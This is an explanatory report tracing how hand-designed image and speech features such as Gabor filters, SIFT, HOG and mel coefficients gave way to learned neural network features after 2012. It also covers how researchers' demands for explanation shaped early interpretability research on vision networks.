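# Hand-designed features, the demand for explainable models, and neural network interpretability

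## Hand-designed features, learned features and what it means to explain a recognizer

A recognizer is a program that takes in an image or a recording and names what is in it, such as a pedestrian, a leopard or a spoken word. Raw input is poorly suited to this. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the numbers for the same leopard change almost completely when the light dims or the animal takes a step. Recognizers therefore work on features, which are measurements that stay fairly steady while irrelevant things change. Until about 2012, most researchers in computer vision and speech recognition used hand-designed features, which they chose themselves based on what they knew of optics, acoustics and the senses of animals. An artificial neural network can instead use learned features, whose form comes from training on examples.

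Many researchers objected that a network of this kind explained nothing, since nobody could explain why it worked or when it would fail (the opacity objection). Interpretability research now tries to explain both. It has repeatedly found that trained networks often contain edge detectors and audio filters that closely resemble the ones designers chose decades earlier, with the audio filters spaced much like human pitch perception. It is not obvious whether this rediscovery answers the opacity objection or strengthens it. The answer depends a good deal on what the features are, and the basic ones are simple enough to work through by hand.

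### Filters, edges and the Gabor function

Most hand-designed image features begin with a filter, a small list or grid of weights that slides over the image. At each position the program multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Take the weights [-1, 0, 1] and a row of pixels in which a dark region meets a bright one: 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80. Over the first three pixels the sum is -10 + 0 + 10 = 0. One step to the right it is -10 + 0 + 80 = 70, one step further it is 70 again, and over the last three pixels it is -80 + 0 + 80 = 0. The output, 0, 70, 70, 0, is zero on the flat stretches and large at the edge. Adding 50 to every pixel would change nothing, because the weights sum to zero, so the filter ignores overall brightness. Mathematicians call this sliding sum a convolution. (Strictly, they reverse the filter first, which here would only flip the sign.)

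Three weights in a row are a crude instrument. They compare pixels at a single spacing and in a single direction, and a speck of noise in either pixel goes straight into the result. The Gabor filter is a smoother, two-dimensional relative: a wave faded out by a bell curve. *Gabor Filter and Rough Clustering Based Edge Detection* (2014) gives its real-valued form as

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

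where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

Here x and y are the position relative to the filter's centre, and g is the weight at that position. The cosine produces stripes, and the exponential fades them out with distance. The remaining symbols are settings:

- λ is the wavelength, the width in pixels of one light stripe plus one dark one.
- θ is the direction that runs across the stripes.
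- φ, the phase, slides the stripes sideways under the bell curve.
- σ is the width of the bell curve.
- γ sets the shape of the patch. Values below 1 make it longer along the stripes.

When θ = 0, the wave runs from left to right, so the stripes are vertical and the filter responds to vertical lines and edges. When φ = 0, a bright stripe lies in the middle with a dark one on each side, which matches a thin bright line well. Shifting the wave by a quarter of a cycle puts a dark stripe next to a bright one, which is in effect [-1, 0, 1] blurred and spread over a patch.

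The physicist Dennis Gabor introduced the function in 1946 for one-dimensional signals, and John Daugman extended it to two dimensions in the 1980s. The chapter *Filter Banks* in the textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision*, by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, describes two advantages. No other function is as tightly localized in both position and spatial frequency. Gabor filters also look very much like the response patterns of some cells in the visual cortex of mammals, which the textbook presents as a hint that they are a sensible starting point. The resemblance also makes Gabor functions useful for modelling biological vision. *A model of figure ground organization incorporating local and global cues* (2020) uses them to represent "simple cells", neurons that respond to an edge or stripe of one orientation.

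In practice, engineers used banks of Gabor filters. *GaborNet* (Alekseev and Bobe, 2019) describes a typical bank of 40 filters, which combines five frequencies with eight orientations. The wavelengths range from 4 to 16 pixels, and the orientations are 22.5 degrees apart. An engineer can calculate every weight in such a bank without looking at any images.

### From edges to SIFT, HOG and a classifier

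A map of edges is not enough to identify an object. The two best-known feature designs of the 2000s got closer by counting edge directions within small regions. Lowe (2004) described one of them, the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*. SIFT first searches an image, at many degrees of blur, for keypoints, which are spots that stand out from their surroundings. It finds about 2,000 of them in a typical image of 500 by 500 pixels. Around each keypoint, it applies the [-1, 0, 1] filter horizontally and vertically, subtracting the pixel on one side from the pixel on the other. Together, the two results give the strength and direction of the local change in brightness. SIFT then rotates its coordinates to the keypoint's dominant direction, divides the surrounding patch into a 4 by 4 grid, and totals the edge strength in each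 of eight directions for each square. The resulting 16 histograms of eight entries make a list of 128 numbers.

Lowe could give a reason for most of these steps. Taking differences between pixels cancels a uniform brightening. Scaling the 128 numbers to a fixed total length cancels a change of contrast. Summing over a square lets an edge move by a few pixels without changing the list much, an idea Lowe took from a model of cells in the visual cortex. But he chose the grid size and number of directions by testing several combinations and keeping the one that matched best, and he chose the cap of 0.2 on any single entry the same way.

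The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, describes a whole window, whereas SIFT describes scattered points. Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, built it to find pedestrians. Their program divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and computes a histogram of edge directions for each cell, with nine bins. An edge at 85 degrees lies between the bins centred on 70 and 90, so it adds a quarter of its strength to the 70-degree bin and three quarters to the 90-degree bin. The program then evens out the contrast within overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 cells. The window has 105 blocks, each with four cells of nine bins, which gives 3,780 numbers.

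In both designs, a separate and fairly simple step then uses the features to recognize objects. Lowe's recognizer looked up each keypoint in a database of keypoints from known objects, and considered an object only when at least three matches agreed on its position, size and orientation. Dalal and Triggs used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that multiplies each of the 3,780 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and reports a pedestrian if the sum passes a threshold. Training on labelled windows set the weights to leave the widest gap between the two classes, but the data had no influence on the features. Yann LeCun, a longtime advocate of neural networks, drew this arrangement in lecture slides from about 2010, *Can Robots Learn to See?*, as a mostly hand-crafted box feeding a "simple" trainable one.

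### The mel scale and the speech recognizer

Speech engineers took their main design idea from hearing. A listener easily tells 200 hertz from 300, but hardly notices the same step at 7,000. The mel scale turns a frequency f in hertz into a number m that follows perceived pitch:

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

At 1,000 hertz this gives about 1,000 mel, and at 8,000 hertz only about 2,840, so the lowest eighth of the frequency range covers just over a third of the mel range. A mel filterbank spaces its bands evenly in mel. The procedure in *Choice of Mel Filter Bank in Computing MFCC of a Resampled Speech* (2014) is to divide the mel range into equal steps and convert each step back to hertz to get the centre of a band. With 40 bands between 0 and 8,000 hertz, the steps are about 69 mel wide. The lowest centre is at roughly 44 hertz and the highest at roughly 7,480, and 14 of the 40 centres are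 below 1,000 hertz. Each band is a triangle of weights that peaks at its centre and overlaps its neighbours, so a band's output is again a weighted sum, now over frequencies.

The filterbank was the middle step of the front end, the stage that turns the waveform into features. The program cuts the sound into overlapping frames a few hundredths of a second long and computes the strength of each frequency in each frame. It sums these strengths within the mel bands and takes logarithms, which compress loud sounds roughly as the ear does. Finally, it applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the band values as a sum of cosine waves, slowest first. The slow waves describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips, and the fast ones describe finer detail. The resulting numbers are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. Speech recognizers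 typically keep only the first 13, according to *Bi-Sampling Approach to Classify Music Mood leveraging Raga-Rasa Association in Indian Classical Music* (2022), and usually add the changes in these numbers from frame to frame.

For decades, recognizers using this front end had two statistical parts, described in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012). A hidden Markov model represents speech as a chain of states, a few for each speech sound. Each state has a probability of continuing or moving on, so the same word can be long or short. For each state, a Gaussian mixture model, which is a sum of many bell curves, gives the probability that the state would produce a particular list of coefficients. The recognizer then searches for the sequence of states, and so of words, that best fits the whole recording. One strong system of the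 time, built for telephone conversations, had 9,304 states with 40 bell curves each, or about 370,000 bell curves, all fitted to data. Although the features were designed by hand, the part of the recognizer that used them was already far too large for anyone to read through.

### Networks that learn the features too

A neural network consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

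In a convolutional network, the weights of the early layers form filters, and each filter slides over the whole image just as [-1, 0, 1] slid over the row of pixels. The first layer outputs a stack of new images, one for each filter. The second layer's filters slide over that stack, so they can respond to combinations, such as two edges meeting at a corner. Between some layers, pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which reduces the effect of small shifts. Older designs used similar operations. Engineers often squared the outputs of two Gabor filters a quarter-cycle apart and added them to measure edge strength regardless of which side is darker. Torralba and colleagues point out that this already amounts to a small two-layer convolutional network. The difference is that engineers chose those weights by hand, while a modern convolutional network learns its weights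 from data.

Training starts with random weights. The program runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes a single number for how wrong the answers were. A calculation called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find whether increasing each weight slightly would raise or lower that number. In a method called gradient descent, the program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used batches of 128 images and went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, making more than 800,000 small adjustments over five or six days on two graphics processors. Nobody programs the network to detect edges, but people still choose the number of layers, the size of the filters and the rule that one filter serves every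 position. That last rule builds in the knowledge that a pattern worth detecting in one corner of an image is probably worth detecting in another.

Labels are not essential for learning features. In sparse coding, one of the methods in LeCun's slides, the program looks for a dictionary of small patterns from which it can rebuild any image patch using only a few at a time. For a patch Y, a dictionary W and a list of coefficients Z, it minimizes

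‖Y − WZ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every nonzero coefficient, and λ (unrelated to the Gabor wavelength) sets the strength of the penalty. Hinton and colleagues used a different method without labels to find good starting weights for their speech networks, one layer at a time, before training with labels. On a large collection of telephone speech, this pretraining lowered the word error rate by less than one percentage point.

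LeCun's slides show how much it can help to learn the features as well as the classifier. On pictures of toys in clutter, a support vector machine working directly on the pixels got 43.3% wrong, a convolutional network got 7.8% wrong, and a support vector machine using the network's learned features got 5.9% wrong. Nearly all the gain came from the features, though raw pixels are a weak baseline and SIFT would have been a fairer one. LeCun also reported a test with few training examples, where hand-designed features worked better than what the network could learn. On a set of 101 object categories with only 30 training images each, SIFT features with a support vector machine recognized 64.6% of images, while a convolutional network trained on labels alone recognized 29.0%.

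### The results of 2012

ImageNet removed the shortage of examples. Its yearly contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories and scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 the winning entry, by Krizhevsky and colleagues, had an error of 15.3%. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures. A single network trained only on the contest data had an error of 18.2%. The runner-up, at 26.2%, averaged several classifiers built on Fisher vectors, which summarize how an image's local descriptors, such as SIFT, differ from those in a typical image.

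That network had eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights. Its first layer held 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, many of them selective for stripes of one width and orientation, much like the filters in a Gabor bank. These 96 filters account for about 35,000 weights, less than 0.1% of the total. In a prologue to a later reprint, the three researchers recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that the field switched to neural networks within a year or two of the contest. Birchfield, who had published a textbook of the older methods in 2018, says in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) that deep learning "eclipsed nearly all of the old methods".

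Speech recognition also moved towards learned features at about the same time, but less completely. Hinton and colleagues report that replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The hidden Markov model stayed, and so did much of the front end. A network for Google's voice input, for example, took 40 mel filterbank outputs per frame. But networks no longer needed the cosine transform. On a standard test of recognizing speech sounds, the best network given plain filterbank outputs had an error rate of 20.7%, compared with 22.4% for the best one given MFCCs. The transform had been used largely because of the Gaussians. Neighbouring mel bands rise and fall together, which the simple Gaussians normally used model poorly, and the transform yields numbers that are roughly independent. So a hand-designed feature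 could reflect the limitations of the classifier as well as how people hear, and a network that doesn't rediscover such a feature has not necessarily missed anything about speech.

### What would count as an explanation

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes and why it gives the outputs it does. The difficulty is finding a description that is true of the network and that a person can follow. Someone with access to all 60 million weights can inspect each one and repeat every multiplication, and still be unable to say why the network called one animal a leopard and another a jaguar.

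The neuroscientist David Marr, who worked on vision in the 1970s, separated three questions about any system that processes information. Later writers have used them as a standard for explanations of networks, and the three-weight filter shows how they differ:

- **Computation:** what does the system compute, and why? The filter finds sharp changes in brightness, because the boundaries of objects tend to produce them.
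- **Algorithm:** by what steps? It subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right, at every position.
- **Implementation:** in what physical or numerical form? Three stored numbers and a processor that multiplies and adds, or, in an animal, a neuron and its connections.

A person who designs a filter such as [-1, 0, 1] has usually answered the first two questions before choosing the numbers. Training produces the numbers directly, so researchers have to answer those two questions afterwards, if they can.

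## What vision and speech researchers asked of a recognizer, and how far their own systems met it

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton give the clearest report of the opacity objection, though they thought it mistaken. In the prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they write that the leading vision conference rejected LeCun's paper in 2012, objecting that a system based on neural networks gave "no insight into how to design a vision system". They add that most vision researchers of the time believed a person had to design such a system carefully, from a detailed understanding of the task. They say these researchers also assumed that nobody would ever get a network to classify objects in natural photographs merely by showing it photographs and the names of the objects in them.

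The winners of the ImageNet contest wrote this account about four years after the rejection, when the field had already adopted neural networks like theirs. They don't name the paper or quote the reviews, so the complaint is in their words and may be harsher or simpler than what the reviewers wrote.

One candidate for the rejected paper is *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which LeCun's group released in February 2012. The date and authors fit, but the prologue doesn't settle whether this was the paper. Scene parsing means labelling every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belongs to. The method groups pixels into a tree of segments by how much they differ from one another, and it also uses learned features. If this was the rejected paper, the reviewers were judging a system partly designed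 by hand, and the reported complaint would apply to only part of it.

### Who asked for explanations

Some vision researchers did want explanations, as an independent witness confirms. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of neural networks and their opponents, quotes an unnamed computer vision researcher on the October 2012 workshop where Krizhevsky presented the ImageNet result. The researcher describes the vision community as people who felt you had to "know how to explain why you put the branches like that" and to understand the features that went with each choice. In the researcher's account, a newcomer then arrived with a big black box, and about ten years of refinement went "out the window".

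The interview took place more than five years later, and the researcher misremembers some details. He or she recalls an error of 17% for the winner and just over 27% for the next three entries, both a little above the published figures, and a network of 100 million weights instead of 60 million. In the same account, someone asks Krizhevsky whether his models are invariant when the image moves, and he doesn't understand the question. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which covers movement in some detail. Its program cut random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from images of 256 by 256 and mirrored them, which made the training set 2,048 times larger. The network was therefore trained on each object in many positions, and it also applied the same filters across the image and pooled the results.

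Still, the scene may reflect a real disagreement about what counts as an answer. Lowe could point to the step in SIFT that tolerates a shift of a few pixels and explain why it does. Krizhevsky and his colleagues could say that they had trained their network on shifted images and that it then made fewer mistakes. That is a good reason to expect the network to tolerate shifts, but nobody could work out from it how large those shifts can be.

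### Who asked for results

Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley who counts himself among the sceptics, hardly mentions explanation in his recollections. He recalls telling Hinton that the vision community would need to see results on the real-world datasets it used, since it regarded the small sets of digits and tiny pictures popular with neural network researchers as toys. Malik likes to think that this conversation helped inspire the 2012 entry. He remembers that people still had practical doubts after the contest about whether the method would work for finding objects in a scene as well as for classifying whole images, and whether other groups could repeat the result. Within a year or two researchers had done both, and he considered the matter settled.

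Pascal Fua, who describes himself as one of the field's "dinosaurs", told CVPR Daily (2020) that when he started his PhD he heard that neural networks did not work and that he should not touch them. He took the advice. The researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembers a similar reaction when LeCun reported ever deeper networks, namely that the new networks worked no better than the previous ones.

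LeCun conceded on slides for a 2008 panel that feature learning had worked less well for object recognition than for handwriting. On Caltech-101, a set of 101 object categories, the slides report a recognition rate of 20% for a convolutional network trained on labels alone, 54% for one that first learned its filters without labels, and 59% for a system built on Gabor filters. In *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) called the standard design with hand-made features the only architecture able to work with 30 training examples per class. He later explained, in remarks quoted in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning*, that the large networks learned their training images perfectly but did badly on new ones.

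LeCun's evidence is mixed on whether better results would have been enough to persuade vision researchers. In a 2014 Reddit Q&A, collected in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he called his networks' results on the standard vision benchmarks "OK but not great" and blamed the small training sets. But he also said that his group had record-breaking results in pedestrian detection, face detection, road sign recognition and semantic segmentation (another name for scene parsing), and that the vision community paid little attention. He said the main vision conferences rarely accepted papers on convolutional networks until 2013. If that is right, reviewers rejected some papers on networks that beat the alternatives, so poor results can't fully explain the rejections. LeCun was not a neutral judge of how his work was received, though he also said that many senior vision researchers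 had welcomed new ideas and that he held no grudge.

The speed of the switch to neural networks is probably the best guide to how much each objection mattered. Between 2012 and 2014 error rates fell a great deal, and most of the field switched even though nobody had explained the networks well enough to satisfy the reviewers in the prologue. So most researchers rejected a method for lacking an explanation only when it did not clearly outperform the alternatives, and they dropped the objection when networks did so by ten percentage points. A smaller group kept asking for explanations, and their writings are a better source on what the demand was.

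### Guarantees about training

A further objection came from machine learning researchers, and it is easy to confuse with the demand for an explanation. They complained that neural networks were "not convex". When the error is a convex function of the weights, its graph is a single bowl, and every downhill path that gradient descent can take leads to the lowest level. Support vector machines have this property. Networks do not. Take a made-up error with a single weight w:

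E(w) = w⁴ − 2w² + 0.5w

E has two valleys, a shallow one near w = 0.93, where E is about −0.52, and a deeper one near w = −1.06, where E is about −1.51. Gradient descent that starts at w = 1.5 and takes small steps will stop in the shallow valley. A network with millions of weights may have many valleys, and nobody could guarantee that training would find a good one.

One French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that for years this was reviewers' only comment on the papers he and others submitted. In 2007, after a leading machine learning conference refused their papers, LeCun and his allies organized their own meeting at a hotel in Vancouver. In his talk there, "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun argued that researchers shouldn't insist on a theory that can't account for what works.

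Convexity guarantees less than the complaint implied. It ensures that a classifier has the best possible weights for its features, but not that the features are good, and it doesn't show which images the classifier will get wrong. Theorists had formulas for an upper limit on a classifier's future error, but LeCun told his Reddit audience that these limits were useless in practice for both support vector machines and networks, and that everyone sensible measured performance on images held back from training. His 2008 slides pointed out that the speech recognizers of the day were not convex either.

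### Speech engineers had already given up on readable systems

In speech recognition, the argument over explicit knowledge came earlier and was largely over by 2012. In a short history in his 2008 slides, LeCun says that researchers looked for good features from about 1965 to 1990. From about 1980 to 1990, they also built expert systems, in which people write down the rules for telling one sound from another. He sums these up as "no learning, failure". From the second half of the 1980s, hidden Markov models, with parameters fitted to data, took over. LeCun attributes their success largely to plenty of data, very large models and learning to segment the sound as part of the training. In his parallel history of handwriting recognition, structural methods failed between 1975 and 1985, and learned methods succeeded after that.

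This neat history supports what the person telling it was arguing at the time, that vision should follow the same course. But the French pioneer, who had worked on speech, handwriting and text, gave Cardon and colleagues a very similar account. He said that people in each of these fields tried for a time to put knowledge into their systems, and that each time a wave of data swept it away. He compared their experience to that of people who believe in a socialist regime all their lives and then watch it collapse.

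The neural networks of 2012 therefore replaced Gaussian mixtures that no one could read. The strong telephone-speech system described earlier had about 370,000 bell curves. Suppose that each one covers 39 measurements per frame, a common choice made up of 13 coefficients, their changes, and the changes in those changes. Each bell curve then needs 39 centres, 39 widths and one weight, or 79 numbers, so the whole system has about 29 million numbers. That is nearly half as many as in the ImageNet network that vision researchers called a black box. The mel filterbank at the front still used the engineers' knowledge of hearing, but everything after it was learned from data.

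### Four demands

Two vision researchers, Alan Yuille and Liu, later spelled out what a good explanation would have contained, which neither the prologue nor the interviews do. They assessed neural networks at length in *Deep Nets* (2018) and published a shorter version in The Gradient, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* (2019). Yuille had been part of the debate before the ImageNet result. In 2011 he and Aude Oliva organized a workshop at MIT on the future of computer vision, where the participants disagreed strongly about neural networks and LeCun predicted, correctly as Yuille and Liu grant, that everyone would soon be using them.

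Together, their articles and the prologue contain at least four different demands. The four names below were coined for this report. The objectors did not separate the demands this way and often combined several.

- Design insight: a recognizer should teach its builders something they can use in the next one. This is the complaint in the prologue, that a network gave "no insight into how to design a vision system".
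- Predictable failure: people should be able to tell in advance which inputs the recognizer will get wrong. The shorter article hopes for algorithms whose explicit structure would let researchers "determine their failure modes".
- Repairable parts: when the recognizer makes a mistake, someone should be able to find the part responsible and fix it. The same article favours models made of explicit parts because this "makes errors easier to diagnose".
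- Knowledge of perception: a recognizer should help to explain how people and animals see or hear. Yuille and Liu report a common criticism that networks "do not capture or explain internal representations or other cognitive processes".

Only the complaint about design is directly linked to the events of 2012. The sources for the other three date from 2018 and 2019, so they aren't evidence of what the reviewers of LeCun's paper had in mind. The demand for knowledge of perception is certainly older, since Yuille and Liu cite a 1991 article by McCloskey from the previous wave of interest in neural networks.

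Yuille and Liu give predictable failure the most attention and support their case with experiments. In one, researchers rendered a virtual sofa from many angles and ran a widely used network-based detector on the images. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed sofas and false alarms, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. In another, researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in a jungle. The network labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird, presumably because guitars appeared with people and jungles with birds in its training images. These networks are from 2018 or earlier, and their particular mistakes matter less than the fact that their builders found them by trying things out.

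Yuille and Liu argue that testing a vision system on sample images will never be enough, because the number of possible scenes grows exponentially. An object with 20 parts, any of which may be hidden behind something else, has 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of visible and hidden parts. That is nearly as many as there are training images in the ImageNet contest, and it covers only one object in one pose against one background. A test set can contain only a tiny fraction of such combinations, so a low average error on it is little evidence of how the system handles the rest. Yuille and Liu make exceptions for medical scans, where the context hardly varies (the pancreas is always close to the duodenum), and for some tasks, such as judging depth from two cameras, where researchers can list the few conditions that cause trouble and test them one by one.

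Malik has a related worry but draws a different conclusion. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jitendra Malik* (2020), he says that getting half of a vision problem right may take a minute, 99% may take five years, and 99.99% may not come in a lifetime. A few wrong pictures in an image search do no harm, but a car at 60 miles per hour has to handle the rare cases too. His example is a driver-assistance system that reacted wrongly to a skateboarder, who did not behave like a pedestrian. Malik thinks enough examples of skateboarders could in principle fix this. He wants failures to become rare but doesn't ask for them to be described in advance.

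Yuille and Liu's remedy is a compositional model, which represents an object explicitly as parts arranged according to rules, somewhat as a grammar builds sentences from words. The program interprets an image by finding the parts and arrangement that could have produced it. If it mistakes a monkey for a human, a person can in principle look up which part it misidentified or which rule it misapplied. Because the model represents parts separately, it can also handle new combinations of them. The main evidence for compositional models comes from CAPTCHAs, the distorted and cluttered letters that websites use to block automated programs, where these models did well and networks did much worse. Yuille and Liu admit that compositional models had been less successful than networks on the standard benchmarks, and that they are hard to build because someone or something has to supply both the parts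 and the grammar.

### How the hand-built systems measured up

The recognizers that networks replaced used SIFT or HOG features with a trained classifier in vision, and mel coefficients with Gaussian mixtures in speech, rather than compositional models of this kind. These systems gave engineers insight into the design of the first stages and let them replace one stage without changing the others. They did much less to make failures predictable or to explain perception.

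The researchers' own systems did best at providing design insight. Lowe's reasons for the steps of SIFT apply to any recognizer that has to cope with changing light. Camera geometry is an even better example. If two photographs show the same scene, the match for a point in one must lie on a particular line in the other, whatever the training data. Fua told CVPR Daily that his group was building such constraints into neural networks, and that fifty years of knowledge were still useful.

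Beyond the first stage, however, designers relied on trial and error much as network builders did. LeCun's 2008 slides describe trials on Caltech-101 with a system that applied 96 learned filters, passed the results through a simple function, pooled them over neighbourhoods and gave them to a linear classifier. The system recognized 16% of the images when the function was a sigmoid, which squashes each result into a fixed range, and 51% when it was the absolute value, which drops the minus signs. Evening out the local contrast before and after the filters raised this to 58%, one point below the system with Gabor filters.

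The filter [-1, 0, 1] suggests why the minus signs matter so much. On a thin bright line with pixels 10, 10, 80, 10, 10, its outputs are 70, 0 and −70. If pooling averages these, the two sides of the line cancel and the result is zero, the same as if there were no line. With absolute values, the average is about 47. In this test, the choice of function after the filters made a difference of 35 points, while Gabor filters, the features that people could explain best and engineers could justify from biology, did about as well as trained filters.

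Network builders learned lessons of the same kind. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that evening out the responses of neighbouring filters lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, overlapping the pooling regions lowered it by 0.3, and removing any one of the convolutional layers made the results worse. These findings give insight into how to design a vision system, so the complaint in the prologue is too strong as worded. The paper doesn't state what the later layers measure in a picture or why they should measure it, but the older methods had no answer to that either. As LeCun wrote on his slides, "We can design the first layer, but not the next layers!"

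A designer trying to predict a recognizer's failures could say exactly what a hand-made feature discards. HOG's nine directions cover half a circle, so it ignores which side of an edge is darker. It also records only totals for each cell, so edges can move around inside a cell with little effect. In the standard pedestrian window of 64 by 128 pixels, 8,192 brightness values become 1,152 histogram entries, which the program then repeats and rescales to produce 3,780 numbers. Any two windows with the same 3,780 numbers will get the same answer. No one could make so definite a prediction about the later layers of a network. But this prediction does not identify which windows the detector will get wrong. That depends on the 3,780 weights, which came from training, and on which objects in the street happen to have upright edges in the right places.

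Hand-designed features gave no protection against misleading data. According to the Gradient article, early vision datasets had blatant biases that researchers soon learned to exploit. Fish were easy to detect in Caltech-101 because no other objects in it had water behind them. A SIFT recognizer that has learned to look for water will presumably miss a fish on a plate, and its builders could not foresee this from the design of SIFT. The sofa and guitar experiments do not show that older systems were more dependable, because they compare networks with human observers and do not include hand-built recognizers.

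Whether these systems had repairable parts depends on what counts as a part. The pedestrian detector's final score is a single weighted sum, so an engineer can trace a false alarm to the cells and edge directions that contributed most. Suppose the detector reports a lamp post as a pedestrian, and the engineer traces the error to strong vertical edges down the middle of the window. The engineer can't simply reduce the weights on those edges, because real pedestrians have vertical edges there too. The usual remedy is to add pictures of lamp posts to the training set and retrain, as one would with a neural network.

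Larger systems were harder to trace. The Fisher vectors behind the runner-up in 2012 start from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to local descriptors such as SIFT. For each Gaussian and each descriptor dimension, the program records two numbers, which measure how far the image's descriptors lie from the Gaussian's centre on average and how their spread differs from the Gaussian's. With 256 Gaussians and descriptors shortened to 64 dimensions, a typical choice, this gives 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers per image. A linear classifier for 1,000 categories then has about 33 million weights, and the runner-up averaged several classifiers. Some support vector machines compare each new image with stored training examples instead of computing a single weighted sum of its features, which is why LeCun, in the answers that FastML collected, called such methods "glorified template matching".

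Whole stages of a speech recognizer were easy to replace because each had a clear job and a known form of output. Engineers could swap the Gaussian mixtures for a neural network and keep the rest. Yuille and Liu propose a similar division for vision as a halfway measure, with networks to detect the parts of objects and a more readable model to relate the parts to one another. A person could then check which parts the networks had detected, even if the inside of the networks remained obscure.

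Engineers who designed features by hand mostly borrowed from research on perception rather than adding to it. They took the mel scale from experiments on listeners and the Gabor filter partly from studies of the visual cortex. A working recognizer showed that these features were good enough for the task, which is weak evidence that a brain uses them in the same way. Other parts had nothing to do with the senses, such as the cosine transform that made mel bands suitable for simple Gaussians. LeCun also objected on his 2008 slides that the popular vision systems had a single stage of feature detection and pooling, while the mammalian visual cortex has several.

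Despite their doubts, Yuille and Liu think networks had more to offer here. Vision experiments had long used simplified images because no model could cope with natural ones, and networks let scientists test theories on realistic images. Yuille and Liu are impressed by how well networks predict the responses of neurons in the ventral stream, the part of the visual system most involved in recognizing objects. But they caution that the retina alone has about fifty types of neuron, and that the brain sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones, which these networks did not do. A network could therefore predict a neuron's response and still be a poor account of how the brain produces it. They accept that the best theory of the brain might be a black box, but they would be very surprised if it were, and they suggest that networks may be opaque only temporarily.

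## How interpretability research began and who built it

Yuille and Liu hoped for vision systems with explicit parts and known failure modes, and interpretability researchers now look for parts and failure modes inside trained networks. This resemblance doesn't prove that the older demand led to the newer research. Vision researchers may have brought the demand with them when they took up networks, neural network researchers may have started for their own reasons, or outsiders may have asked for explanations and paid for them. There is evidence for all three accounts, though the first holds mainly for vision.

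### Vision researchers who switched to networks

Oxford's Visual Geometry Group changed how it located objects between the 2012 and 2013 ImageNet contests, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman report in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Its 2012 entry used part-based models and Fisher vectors and had an error of 50.0%. In 2013 the group used a network trained only to name what was in a picture. It located the object with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the network's answer. The error fell to 46.4%, still far above the winner's 29.9%.

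Zisserman had earlier helped introduce "visual words", a fixed vocabulary for sorting SIFT descriptors, and Vedaldi had co-written a popular free implementation of SIFT. They said they wanted to explain networks because networks had become the standard choice, so it now mattered what the networks had learned.

Other researchers followed a similar path. Antonio Torralba at MIT had helped design GIST, a summary of a scene's layout based on oriented filters. In 2013 his group released HOGgles, which turns HOG features back into pictures, and he later worked on *Network Dissection* (2017), which matches units in a network with things people can name. Song-Chun Zhu and Ying Nian Wu modelled textures in the 1990s with filters chosen from a bank that included Gabor filters. Two decades later, they helped develop a way to train a network so that each filter in a late layer responds to a single part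 of an object.

Devi Parikh was looking for faults in recognition systems before neural networks became dominant. In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (2011), she and Larry Zitnick divided a part-based detector into stages and had people do the work of individual stages. They found that detecting the parts was the weakest stage. Parikh later helped develop Grad-CAM, a widely used method for showing which regions of an image a network relied on.

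These careers are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost everyone in computer vision before 2012 used hand-designed features, so almost any vision researcher who later explained networks would have such a past. Better evidence is that researchers applied the same tools to both hand-designed and learned features. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes training a network to reconstruct images from HOG, SIFT and another hand-designed feature, as well as from the layers of a deep network. The reconstructions showed that the hand-designed features kept "surprisingly rich information". Although people had chosen every step in computing these features, they hadn't known how much of the image the features preserved.

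### Finding faults in the 2012 network

The paper closest to the old complaint came from New York University. Rob Fergus had studied under Zisserman, and in 2003 he helped design a model that recognized motorbikes and faces as arrangements of parts. By 2009 he was publishing with LeCun on learned features, so he had moved towards networks well before the ImageNet result. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) built networks themselves, and in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* they repeated the demand for design insight. They begin by saying that nobody clearly understood why large networks performed so well or how to improve them, and that without this understanding "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error".

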